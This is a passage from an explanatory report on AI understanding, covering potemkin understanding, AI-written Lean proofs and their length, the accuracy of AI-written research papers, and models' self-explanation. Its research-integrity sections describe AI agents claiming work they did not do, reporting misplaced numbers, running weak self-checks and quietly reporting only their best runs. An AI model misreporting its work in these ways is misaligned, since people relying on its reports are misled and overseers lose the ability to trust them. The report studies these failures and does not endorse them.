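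The true rate could be lower than this figure, although Mancoridis and colleagues call it a lower bound because a lenient marker can miss mistakes. They also asked each model to write some slightly wrong answers, and counted a failure if the model then marked one as right. A model that accidentally wrote a correct answer and recognised it would fail this test without having misunderstood anything.

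A reply on LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human baseline. The missing baseline is a serious problem because the whole argument depends on a claim about what people would do. The critic also complains that doubling the error rates makes them look worse, and halves every number in the results. This is a mistake for generation and editing, because those rates were never doubled. Even with the halved numbers, the critic accepts that the models did poorly and doubts that people would fail as often.

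When Mancoridis and colleagues required both a correct definition and several correct classifications, the models that passed did only modestly better on further questions. But models that reason before answering contradicted themselves far less about their own examples. On a scale where 1 is as bad as guessing, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03 and GPT-4o scored 0.64. Some of the incoherence may therefore have been a weakness of older models.

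The general idea is older than the term "potemkin". In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), West and colleagues proposed that models may be able to produce impressive work without being equally able to understand such work, whereas people usually need that understanding to produce it. Their experiments with text and images mostly supported this, though the results varied with the task.

*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) tested six models on 1,360 cases about cause and effect. In two of the cases, a character correctly points out that an improvement might be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. All six models said that this did explain the improvement, but nobody could know that without a control group. All six models failed together on only six cases in total.

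So a correct explanation shows that a model has learned how people explain an idea, but it doesn't show that the model can use the idea. Newer models seem able to use the ideas they explain more often than the models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested.

### A follow-up question

One trial in Peters and Chin-Yee's collection illustrates how to tell whether a summariser has understood a finding or only copied it. The trial tested the drug dulaglutide on young people with type 2 diabetes, some of whom were also taking metformin or insulin. Over 26 weeks, a weekly dose controlled blood sugar better than a placebo, but had no effect on body-mass index.

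A faithful summary would be: "In a 26-week trial, weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes, but didn't change their body-mass index." LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in such patients. Its summary omits the trial's length and the comparison with a placebo, and adds a claim about safety that isn't in the original conclusion.

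The faithful version is better, but a program could produce it by trimming the last sentence of the abstract. Would the result still show that dulaglutide works if the patients on metformin had stopped taking it early in the trial, but only in the placebo group? It wouldn't, because metformin also lowers blood sugar, so the placebo group would have got worse for a reason unrelated to dulaglutide.

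A model might get this right simply by answering that any change would spoil the trial. To guard against that, a tester can also ask what would happen if the metformin patients in both groups had stopped taking the drug. The comparison would still be fair as long as the groups contained similar numbers of these patients, though it would provide less evidence about taking the two drugs together. The two questions differ by only a few words but have opposite answers, neither of which appears in the abstract, so getting both right requires an understanding of why the trial compares the groups.

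### What a sound test needs

These questions would be a better test if the trial were unpublished. Doctors have presumably discussed this one online, and a model may have learned their criticisms in training. *Not too long do read* (2025) reports that AI one-line summaries of papers sometimes reproduce text from the training set. Baumgärtel and colleagues tested eight models for memorisation and found none, since the models completed abstracts from before their training ended no better than later ones. But that check detects only recall of the wording, and a model can have learned a finding without being able to recite the abstract. Agents that can search the web can find the answers even more easily, as the Cochrane experiment showed. The safest test therefore uses unpublished work and a model with no web access.

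Experts need to do the marking, because automatic measures of accuracy can favour copying. The researchers who made the discovery know it best, but they may not be impartial. WS-DL's *If LLMs can write abstracts* (2026), a blog post, suggests that authors who know an AI summarised their paper will find fault with the summary's phrasing and structure even if it contains no real errors. So the markers shouldn't know who or what wrote each summary, and people who have read the same unpublished work should write some of the summaries. Those people should also answer the follow-up questions, which would supply the baseline that Mancoridis and colleagues lacked.

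The markers also need narrow questions. In Stenzl and colleagues' study, experts agreed moderately well about whether a given fact was faithful to the source (0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but hardly at all about which summaries were more relevant (0.11). Marks should be more reliable if markers are asked whether a summary keeps the limits of the original claim, or whether an answer about a changed experiment is correct, than if they are asked to rate the summary or answer out of 10.

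The original researchers are also the best people to write the questions about changed conditions, because they know what their result depends on. When a model did the research, there may be no person who knows this.

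## How well AI systems explain the proofs they find

In most sciences, people trust a new result partly because whoever found it can explain it. Once a computer has checked a proof in Lean, mathematicians no longer need an explanation to trust the result. AI systems produced many such proofs in the autumn of 2026, so we can judge how well they explain their results without also asking whether the results are true.

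### Why mathematicians want more than theorems

The geometer Bill Thurston held that "the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves," a remark the mathematician Bessis (2026) uses as an epigraph in *The fall of the theorem economy*. Avigad's account of understanding as a set of abilities makes this idea more specific. On that account, a proof explains its theorem well if readers can do more after reading it, for example rebuild the argument from a short plan, see where it would fail if an assumption changed, or adapt it to another problem.

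In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, applied this standard to AI in a letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they regard solving problems as only a proxy for understanding. They think AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks.

Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, gave a practical reason to agree. He argues that people who lack some crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know, so they can't simply ask for it. For example, someone who asks for the fastest way to do a calculation may not realise that she could avoid the calculation.

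Announcing a result without explaining it can also discourage others from explaining it. Bessis says his best theorem appeared only as a remark on the last slide of a conference talk. He hoped a younger mathematician would write it up, but later realised that by claiming the result he had removed the incentive. OpenAI may have done something similar on a much larger scale in October 2026, when it released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call the release "industrial pollution". They argue that a theorem becomes part of mathematics only after people have read, criticised, generalised and absorbed it, and there are far too few readers for so many proofs.

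The point about readers holds even if all the manuscripts are correct. But DeMillo and Lipton treat the attention needed to digest a proof as something only people can supply, and AI tools have since started to help with that work.

### Seventeen million lines of Lean

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all of the function's zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line in the complex plane. If this is true, it gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can be from its expected value.

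On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, one of the two people who had used Claude to find record elliptic curves, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the same model. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that he posted a four-page note but no paper. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, and it also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are close relatives of the zeta function.

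Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, recounts how the Lean community examined the code. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard had recently posted four questions to ask about such a release:

- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the stated theorem?
- Does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every step?

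Within a day the community had satisfactory answers to the four questions, and Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes its announcement of "full confidence" in the proof. None of the questions was about why the hypothesis is true, and the code does very little to explain this. Only one of the files contained any comments, according to Jay's report for the Chinese outlet 量子位, *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (2026).

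Alpöge had also generated a version in ordinary mathematical prose, which was more than 250,000 pages long. He recalls that its first theorem began with the observation that a number other than 1/2 is either greater or less than 1/2. No mathematician needs to be told this, and a writer who knew which steps matter would have left it out. Alpöge thought publishing such a document would be inappropriate.

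The four-page note is much more helpful, at least to specialists. In it, Alpöge compares the proof to an argument by Stepanov for an easier relative of the hypothesis, which concerns curves over finite number systems. Stepanov's method limits the number of points on a curve by building a function with a zero repeated many times at each point. The same principle applies to polynomials. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each zero is counted ten times, at most 100 are different.

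Mathematicians find repeated zeros by differentiating, but we can't differentiate whole numbers in the ordinary sense. Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeats with a chain of operations called theta lifts. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, so a sum up to a million would need about a thousand. Alpöge expects this detail to astonish other mathematicians.

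A number theorist can learn from the note which earlier proof to think of and what replaces its missing ingredient. These are valuable hints of the kind that Gowers proposed counting, but they leave almost all of the work to the reader. Alpöge, who presents the proof, also says that he is paraphrasing an AI-written summary in the parts where Claude is the expert and he isn't, and that the result might make no sense.

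Other people soon began to write a better explanation. By 22 November the mathematician Michael Rubinstein had posted a 265-page guide to the argument for the zeta function, written with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. Rubinstein (2026) writes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two further estimates. It then reduces the inequality to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms, none of which it proves outright.

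The guide shows a reader how the main parts of the argument depend on one another, which is a large part of understanding it, but she still has to trust Lean for the thirteen hypotheses. Even so, this is remarkable progress for two days' work, and AI models helped with it, which counts against the idea that machine-made proofs must remain poorly understood because people don't give them enough attention.

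A readable text can also be wrong. Torres notes that on the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it.

### A five-page counterexample

Claude's paper on the invariant subspace problem, from 2 December 2026, is at the other extreme. The problem is about operators, which are rules for moving the points of a space that respect addition and scaling. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a point out of it. For example, one operator shifts every number in an infinite list one place to the right and puts a zero at the front:

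(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) → (0, x₁, x₂, …)

The lists that begin with zero form an invariant subspace because the operator turns each of them into another list that begins with zero. For decades mathematicians asked whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with well-behaved lengths and angles) has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has none.

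*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) confirms that three separate programs accept the Lean version. The auditors also checked that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class, so a statement about those would have added much less.

The paper is only five pages long, so specialists can hope to become sure of the theorem and learn why it is true by reading it. They can also study the operator by calculating with it, looking for a simpler one, or asking which of its features are essential. On Avigad's account, these are all signs of understanding. But the counterexample leaves open which operators do have invariant subspaces.

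We can't conclude that Claude explained this result well and the Riemann hypothesis badly. The Riemann hypothesis argument appears to be much longer and draws on far more theory, so any account of it would be harder to write. Anthropic's researchers also read the five-page paper before its release and improved the presentation, so we can't tell how clear Claude's own draft was.

### Proofs that are hard to build on

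Buzzard (2026) asked, in effect, whether clumsy proofs matter if a computer can check them. He is formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and needs many facts about elliptic curves. In *sloplib*, a February thread on a forum for Lean users, he said he expected AI-written proofs to be about ten times too long, but wondered what exactly would be wrong with letting AI write parts of Mathlib when progress by hand is so slow.

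In early December, researchers reported a study of how theorems get reused. Barlark's *AI Writes Math Proofs Twenty Times Longer Than Humans Do* (2026), an AI-written news item, summarises the results. The researchers define compression debt, a measure of how much of a proof is written out in full instead of being split into named lemmas that later work can use. For example, if three theorems need the same 40-line argument, proving it once as a lemma takes 40 lines plus three citations, while repeating it takes 120 lines and leaves no lemma for later proofs to cite.

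The researchers compared 192 main theorems by OpenAI's agents with the main theorems of 51 human-led projects, and with Mathlib. The agents' proofs had far more compression debt and were roughly twenty times as long as human proofs of statements of similar length. But every group, including the agents, was less likely to use a theorem with more compression debt. Once the researchers controlled for a theorem's length, agents chose theorems with the same amount of debt as people did.

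Compact theorems seem to be as useful to agents as to people, although agents rarely write them. This answers Buzzard's question, at least in part. A badly organised library would slow down all later users, including the AI systems that wrote it.

The figure of twenty may be misleading, because a statement's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, but its proof is very long. If the agents' theorems were harder than the human ones, some of the extra length would have been unavoidable.

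The purpose of a proof also affects how it is written. *Lean Census* (2026) found that proofs in AI-written libraries are longer and state more intermediate facts than those in human-written libraries, and that more of their text is in declarations used only once. But one-off proofs by members of the Mathlib community have much the same structure. People who only want to prove a single result apparently don't write for reuse either. The AI libraries still differed from these one-off proofs in other ways, such as having more declarations marked as private, which stops other files from using them.

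### How much repetition the authors remove

Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, examined individual proofs. He compiled 96 of the 524 projects in OpenAI's library, containing about 36,000 theorems, and compared them with Mathlib, two human research projects and some smaller AI-written collections.

His measure relies on a classic result in logic. Most proofs establish intermediate claims and then use them. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen showed that these claims are never strictly necessary, because you can replace every use of a claim with its proof. Doing this may make the proof much longer. A claim used only once saves nothing, but a ten-step argument used three times takes 30 steps to write out, compared with 10 steps plus a little bookkeeping if the author names it. In Aryal's scheme, a claim whose proof has p steps and which is used u times is worth naming if

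(u − 1) × p > u + 1

Every proof can therefore be compared with a version of itself that has no intermediate claims. Suppose that version has 400 steps, and naming every repeated argument worth naming would reduce it to 100. The available compression is log₂(400/100), or 2 bits. If the useful claims the author named reduce it to 200 steps, they save 1 bit, or 50% of what was available. The table gives this percentage for each collection, first for all proofs and then for those that use no automation (ready-made procedures that fill in routine steps). The last column shows how often the intermediate claims make a proof longer overall.

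| Collection | Compression used | Without automation | Proofs that their claims make longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 73% | 86% | 13% |
| Human research projects | 61% | 82% | 26% |
| OpenAI's library | 31% | 55% | 40% |
| Sphere packing (Math Inc's Gauss) | 14% | 33% | 50% |
| Putnam competition (AxiomProver) | 30% | – | 67% |

By this measure, human authors organise their proofs considerably better than AI systems do. Automation explains some of the gap, because its output is repetitive and authors can't name the pieces inside it. But a clear difference remains in proofs that don't use automation.

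But these amounts are small. An average proof in OpenAI's library has 0.115 bits of compression available and uses 0.035. Using the rest would make it only about 5% shorter, so repetition within proofs can't be why the agents' main theorems are twenty times as long. The median theorem in OpenAI's library takes 27 steps, slightly fewer than the 29 in the human research projects, though more than Mathlib's 18.5. The extra length must come mostly from how the long arguments are put together, or from the main theorems in particular.

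The last column may also be unfair to the AI systems. To prove that a ≤ c + 1 from a ≤ b and b ≤ c, an author might first state that a ≤ c. This extra claim makes the proof longer, but it shows the reader how far the argument has got. About three quarters of the intermediate claims in Mathlib are used just once and don't shorten the proof. OpenAI's proofs contain over three times as many claims per step as Mathlib's, but Aryal didn't test whether people find them helpful or distracting.

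The measure also misses the generality that mathematicians value most in a lemma. A good lemma usually covers many different cases, but the measure counts an argument as repeated only if the two copies are identical. It would not penalise a proof that treats 6 and 10 separately without showing that both arguments work for any even number.

Aryal also compared the text of the proofs, using a simple language model trained on Mathlib. OpenAI's code took 7.00 bits per token to predict, compared with 6.67 for human research projects and 5.15 for Mathlib code left out of the training data. About three quarters of the gap between OpenAI and Mathlib came from the names that authors chose. A high score mostly indicates that an author doesn't follow Mathlib's conventions.

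### Which parts of a proof agents work on

Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026), in *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, studied what agents do when they join a proof in progress, whereas the studies above examined finished proofs. They went through more than 6,000 saved changes from nine human-led Lean projects. At each point they asked Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 to take the next step, and compared the agents' edits with what the people had done.

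Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of any part of a proof they want to postpone. Between 59% and 92% of the definitions that the agents modified contained "sorry", compared with 19% for people. The agents mostly made isolated changes, whereas 62% of the definitions that people edited were connected to another one they edited at the same time. People also deleted 4,913 definitions, while no agent deleted more than 618.

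Authors often leave gaps because they aren't yet sure they have stated the claim correctly. People later changed the statement in 25% to 48% of the gaps that an agent had chosen to work on, depending on the agent. In those cases, the agent would have proved something the project no longer needed.

Agents also preferred to work near the two ends of a proof, close to the basic facts or the final theorem. People worked more on the intermediate lemmas, where Gyevnár and DeDeo expect to find a proof's main ideas. Writing those lemmas also involves deciding how to divide up the argument. If agents tend to avoid that decision when people leave it open, they may make it badly when they have to write a whole proof alone. That would fit the findings on compression debt, though Gyevnár and DeDeo didn't test it.

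The researchers also used a language model to measure how surprising each piece of proof was, in the same sense as pretraining loss. Agents tended to pick proofs with surprising text and rewrote them to be more predictable, while people's edits left the average surprise almost unchanged. A language model would need fewer bits to encode the agents' versions. That doesn't make them easier for a person to understand, and a proof may be surprising because it contains a new idea.

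The instruction was very vague, and filling a marked gap is a reasonable way to interpret it. An agent told to make the proof easier to follow might have behaved quite differently. The three models are also older than the ones that produced the major results of late 2026.

### Whether length shows a lack of understanding

The length of AI-written proofs doesn't show that the systems fail to understand them, since a system that understood its argument perfectly could write code as sprawling as one that didn't. Lean accepts a 5,000-line proof as readily as a 50-line one, so a system rewarded only for correct proofs gains nothing by looking for a shorter version. It faces none of the pressure to be brief that mathematicians face from their readers and their own limited memory.

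A better test is to ask for a shorter proof. Aryal describes several tools for shortening proofs, including ProofOptimizer, a model trained to simplify them, which more than halves their length on competition problems. More than a third of the proofs by the first language-model prover for Lean were shorter than Mathlib's to begin with. Much of the length of machine-made proofs therefore seems to depend on what developers ask for.

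Volunteers first tried to trim the Riemann proof automatically by deleting code that the final theorems never used. Jay reports that this could remove at most about 8% of the code, and that the trimmed version never compiled. So nearly all of the code contributed to the final theorems, even if inefficiently. The final argument made up 6.6% of the code, and the rest developed the theory that the argument needed. Mathlib lacked much of this theory, so any author would have had to supply a good deal of it.

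On 25 November, five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a complete rewrite produced with Claude. The rewrite cut the code by about 99.5%, from roughly 15 million lines to about 76,000. An ordinary computer can compile it in an hour or two, whereas the original took a powerful machine 21 hours. Rubinstein confirmed that it proves exactly the same five theorems. By contrast, the study of compression debt found that ordinary maintenance shortens human proofs by only a few percent over several years.

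The original proof looked like a good candidate for opaque understanding, which is too complex to display or teach. The rewrite shows that at least 99% of the proof's length came from how it was written, not from the mathematics. The rewrite is weaker evidence about what Claude understood, because people at Anthropic took part and nobody has said who found the simplifications. A cleaner test would give the original code to a model working alone and count how many lines it could cut.

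Besides the compact edition, Sernau's team released a readable edition with documentation and a guide to its structure. It has about 300,000 lines of code and is four times as long as the compact edition, because the shortest code isn't the easiest to follow. If understanding simply meant having the shortest description, the compact edition would be the better explanation, but the team evidently didn't think it was.

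The two editions would suit an experiment. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) recalls his 1980s research, in which programmers thought aloud while modifying software. He hopes that what people have learned about understanding programs will carry over to proofs. A similar study could give number theorists one edition each and ask them to work out what would change if an assumption were weaker. If readers of the longer edition did better, that would show that some of its extra length was useful.

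Shortening a proof also does nothing to ensure that the accompanying paper describes it correctly. Aryal reports that the researchers Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found discrepancies when they compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with the Lean code behind it. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives, but the formal theorem cited for it uses five. An estimate involving pressure and its proof also had discrepancies. The researchers didn't conclude that the paper's argument was wrong, but a reader of those passages would have learned a different argument from the one the computer had checked.

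## Whether models report their own research and reasoning accurately

Lean can certify a proof even if the accompanying paper describes it badly. No program can certify a claim about brain chemistry or solar cells, so readers of an AI-written report on those subjects depend much more on the report's accuracy. A model can misstate what it found, or it can state the finding correctly but give a wrong account of how it got there. These two failures have different implications for whether the model understands its result.

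### Sound analyses, weaker conclusions

Kosmos is a research system from the company Edison Scientific. A scientist gives it a dataset and a goal, and it spends up to 12 hours analysing the data, searching the literature and proposing hypotheses. It then writes three or four reports, in which every statement cites either a publication or the analysis it came from.

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to check them. The experts didn't see Kosmos's code or citations. They tried to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or to find support for it in the literature. (The counts below follow from the published percentages.)

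| Type of statement | Accurate | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The synthesis statements interpret the data in light of the literature, so they are the best evidence about understanding of the three types. Kosmos did worst on them. But 19 statements is a small sample, and experts can reasonably disagree about an interpretation in a way they can't about a calculation.

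One of Kosmos's successes shows how a synthesis can claim more than its data support. Kosmos analysed brain chemistry in mice whose brains suffered less injury after cooling. Its figures for the main substances almost exactly matched those from a then unpublished analysis by human researchers, and it reached the same conclusion, that the cooled brain recycles the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Kosmos also tried to rule out the rival explanation that the brain was making them from scratch. But the data recorded only how much of each substance was present, not how fast the brain was making it. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that such data can't settle the question.

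Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, independently tested three of Kosmos's hypotheses about radiation biology. One was that cells with more active DNA-damage genes before irradiation respond more strongly to it through p53, a protein that helps protect against cancer. The data covered only four cell lines, and the correlation was −0.40, the opposite sign from what one would expect. When Nusrat and Nusrat replaced Kosmos's five genes with random sets of five, 76% of the sets gave a correlation at least as strong. Kosmos had presented the link as an interesting discovery. Kosmos did better with a gene called CDO1, whose activity had a correlation of 0.70 with another part of the radiation response. Only 0.4% of random genes matched that.

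Both evaluations tested whether Kosmos's claims were true, which isn't quite the same as whether it reported its work accurately. An agent can accurately describe a flawed analysis, or reach a true conclusion but misdescribe how it got there. Checking the accuracy of a report requires comparing it with the records of the agent's work.

### Papers that don't match the work

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 135 papers. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own research. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15 and submitted a paper, code and logs for each. The instructions warned the agents that every number in a paper had to trace to a log. GPT-6 Astra then checked each paper against its code and logs four times, using a list of specific questions.

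The judge found at least one integrity failure in 114 of the papers. In 90, the paper didn't match the code. In 85, some numbers didn't match the records, and 68 reported work that the agent hadn't done. Only 21 had misleading comparisons or conclusions.

| Agent | Papers | Paper doesn't match code | Numbers contradict records | Claims work not done | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
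| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Six other agents | 90 | 80 | 77 | 61 | 0 |

A paper fails if it fails a single check, so the total of 114 makes the typical paper look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra passed 98% of the checks, but four of its papers still failed. The strict rule alone doesn't explain the results of the six weakest agents, which passed only 54% to 67% of the checks.

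GPT-6 Astra was also judging its own papers. To see how much the judge mattered, *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. It passed 12, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed 6, so the overall failure rate clearly depends on the judge. But both judges rated the OpenAI agents' papers as the cleanest, so GPT-6 Astra's favourable view of them probably isn't just favouritism.

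Many of the mismatches are small. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs show 320, and another reported ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. These errors misstate how the agent got its result, but the result may still be correct. More seriously, one paper described a model with a term that the final simulation never applied. Its numbers may have been right, but they came from a different model.

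Some false reports probably came from poor checking. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs, and in 58 of them the agent had accepted a weak check or ignored evidence that something was wrong. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four kinds of mathematical function at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, but the program took its list of experiments from the same script. The program reported that all 41 runs were complete, although four planned experiments had never started.

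### Misplaced or invented numbers

A number that contradicts the records may be invented, or it may be a real result from a different experiment. To tell which, Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Of these, 211 were results, and the rest were mostly settings. The annotators traced 158 of the results to the right experiment. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files only as something else, and 6 didn't appear at all. After correcting for how they chose the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are in the files but belong to something else.

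One paper reported a score of 0.9992 for the agent's new method, but in the files that score belonged to the older method it was being compared with. Another paper reported the result of a single run as the average of three runs.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that misplaced numbers are a major problem and that numbers with no source are a minority. The percentage is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because an agent's files contain so many numbers that almost any value turns up somewhere. When the researchers altered the last digits of reported numbers, 88% of the altered values also appeared in the files. An annotator would therefore usually have classed an invented number as misplaced. The recurring patterns, such as an average confused with a single run, are better evidence of real mix-ups, as is the judge's finding that agents almost never typed results directly into their code.

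A person who copies a figure from the wrong row of a table may still understand the experiment. The mistake is more worrying if it reverses the main finding and they don't notice, because someone who understood why the new method should beat the old one, and by roughly how much, would have a reason to question the score. A wrong account of the result is therefore evidence against understanding, and stronger evidence when the error doesn't fit the rest of the paper.

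### Leaving things out and claiming too much

A report can also mislead even if all its numbers are correct. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, a 2026 case study in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. If 20 runs of the same method differ only by luck, the best will typically be almost two standard deviations above the average. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all. When the evaluator removed the selection that the task didn't allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

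The agents' transcripts showed that they knew what they were doing. The omission here is poor evidence that they lacked understanding, since they had the relevant fact and left it out. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of 100 research tasks, has a category for this kind of failure, in which an agent acknowledges contrary evidence during its analysis and then ignores it in its conclusions.

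Such omissions may not be common everywhere. The papers in *Into the Unknown* failed only 5% of the judge's checks for selective reporting, but 32% of its checks for disclosing what the agent had held fixed. The judge may have missed some selective reporting, because an unreported run is harder to spot than a wrong number.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found more honest behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 to spend on each. They reviewed the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a conclusion more compelling. The agents had started with more marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative findings.

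Yet all 15 of the papers that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for Lee and colleagues failed the integrity check. The two findings are compatible, because Kirgis and colleagues were looking for results that an agent had made to look better than they were, whereas Lee and colleagues' stricter check also catches honest mistakes. The agents in the two case studies also went through many rounds of AI review, and tended to respond to criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.

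The original authors still rejected both papers, partly because the conclusions claimed too much. In one project, the agent had to find a signal that would warn when new data differ from the data a model is working from. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal would help. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". Models also broaden other people's findings when they summarise them, but here the agent was generalising from a few tests it had designed and run itself. It reported the experiments accurately but drew too broad a conclusion from them, which is stronger evidence against its understanding than a miscopied number would be.

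Training could also produce false reports. If developers reward papers that look complete and impressive, an agent may learn to claim ten repetitions even when it could easily have checked and found nine. None of these studies can show how the developers rewarded reports, so we can't tell how much of the misreporting comes from such rewards.

One way to test whether incentives explain the errors in the papers is to ask a model only to check the numbers, which removes the incentive to impress a reader. Alfaqeeh and colleagues did something close to this with Claude Opus 5.5. They gave it each number with the surrounding text and the three best-matching entries from the agent's files, and asked whether the number was traceable. It recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 misplaced ones, so incentives are unlikely to be the whole explanation. A closer test would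 ask each agent to check its own paper in a new session, with all its logs.

### Describing internal computations

An agent can reread the logs of its experiments, but it has no such record of the computation inside the model. When a chatbot explains how it chose an answer, the explanation may be plausible and have nothing to do with what happened. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested whether training can make such explanations accurate. They needed to know the right answers without relying on the model's word, so they used three established ways of studying a model from outside:

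- **Features:** They took a pattern of activity inside the model and looked for the description that best predicts which words trigger it, such as "city names".
- **Patching:** They gave the model the words "Paris is the capital of", replaced part of its internal activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of", and checked whether its answer changed.
- **Hints:** They added a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question and checked whether the model's answer changed when they removed it.

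They then trained models to state these outcomes and tested them on new cases. The table shows how often a trained model got the outcome exactly right, including the new answer if there was one. Both models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, have about 8 billion weights.

| Model explained | Model giving the explanation | Patching | Hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 64.0% | 62.7% |
| Qwen | Llama | 54.1% | 14.6% |
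| Llama | Llama | 48.6% | 18.2% |
| Llama | Qwen | 41.7% | 33.1% |

On patching, Qwen and Llama each explained themselves better than the other model could. On hints, each model explained itself better than it explained the other. But Qwen still explained Llama's answers to the hint questions better than Llama did, so a model's advantage in explaining itself doesn't always make up for being weaker.

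The results for features suggest that a model's similarity to the model it describes matters more than whether they are the same model. Llama-3.1-8B described its own features better than Qwen did, but the slightly older Llama-3-8B described them about as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. A Llama model nearly nine times as large did worse at first, but caught up on one measure after the researchers taught it to translate between the two models' internal representations. In the patching test, Qwen still scored 59.9% when the researchers withheld the replacement activity, so most of its success didn't depend on access to that activity.

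Training made a large difference. Before training, Qwen got only 5% of its own patching outcomes exactly right, and Llama 3%. Untrained Qwen reported that the hint had affected its answer in just 0.4% of cases, although the questions were chosen so that the hint affected about half of its answers. An ordinary chatbot's statement that it ignored a hint is therefore very weak evidence that it did. The test also trained one copy of each model to explain a second, frozen copy, so even the best explainers were describing a model slightly different from themselves.

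### Predicting their own answers

Zeng, Assis and Wang (*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, 2026) asked models questions about their own behaviour, such as whether a change to a prompt would change their answer. To find the correct response, they ran the model several times on each version of the prompt and compared its most common answers. They then asked the model separately what it would do.

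In one test, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both gave the correct answer, 623, to a school mathematics problem. After the researchers added a short misleading statement to the problem, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine out of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. When shown both versions, each model reported that its answer wouldn't change.

Claude Opus 4.7 was also asked how likely it was to use any of a list of built-in functions, such as one for finding a maximum, in a short program. It put the chance at 92%, saying this was the standard approach, but it used any of them in only one of five attempts. The model seems to have described how people usually write such a program rather than how it would.

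Raw accuracy can be misleading in these tests, because a model whose answer changes in only 5% of cases would be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple rule that ignores the particular example, such as always giving the most common outcome. Current models do somewhat better than such rules but still have much room for improvement. Zeng and colleagues also trained three open models with reinforcement learning, which raised the overall scores of all three.

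The improvement need not come from introspection. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) had earlier argued that models can learn about themselves by introspection, and compared how well a model predicts itself with how well another model predicts it. Zeng and colleagues made a similar comparison and found no consistent advantage for a model's predictions of itself. Qwen sometimes predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself, though self-prediction did have an advantage in one other pair of models.

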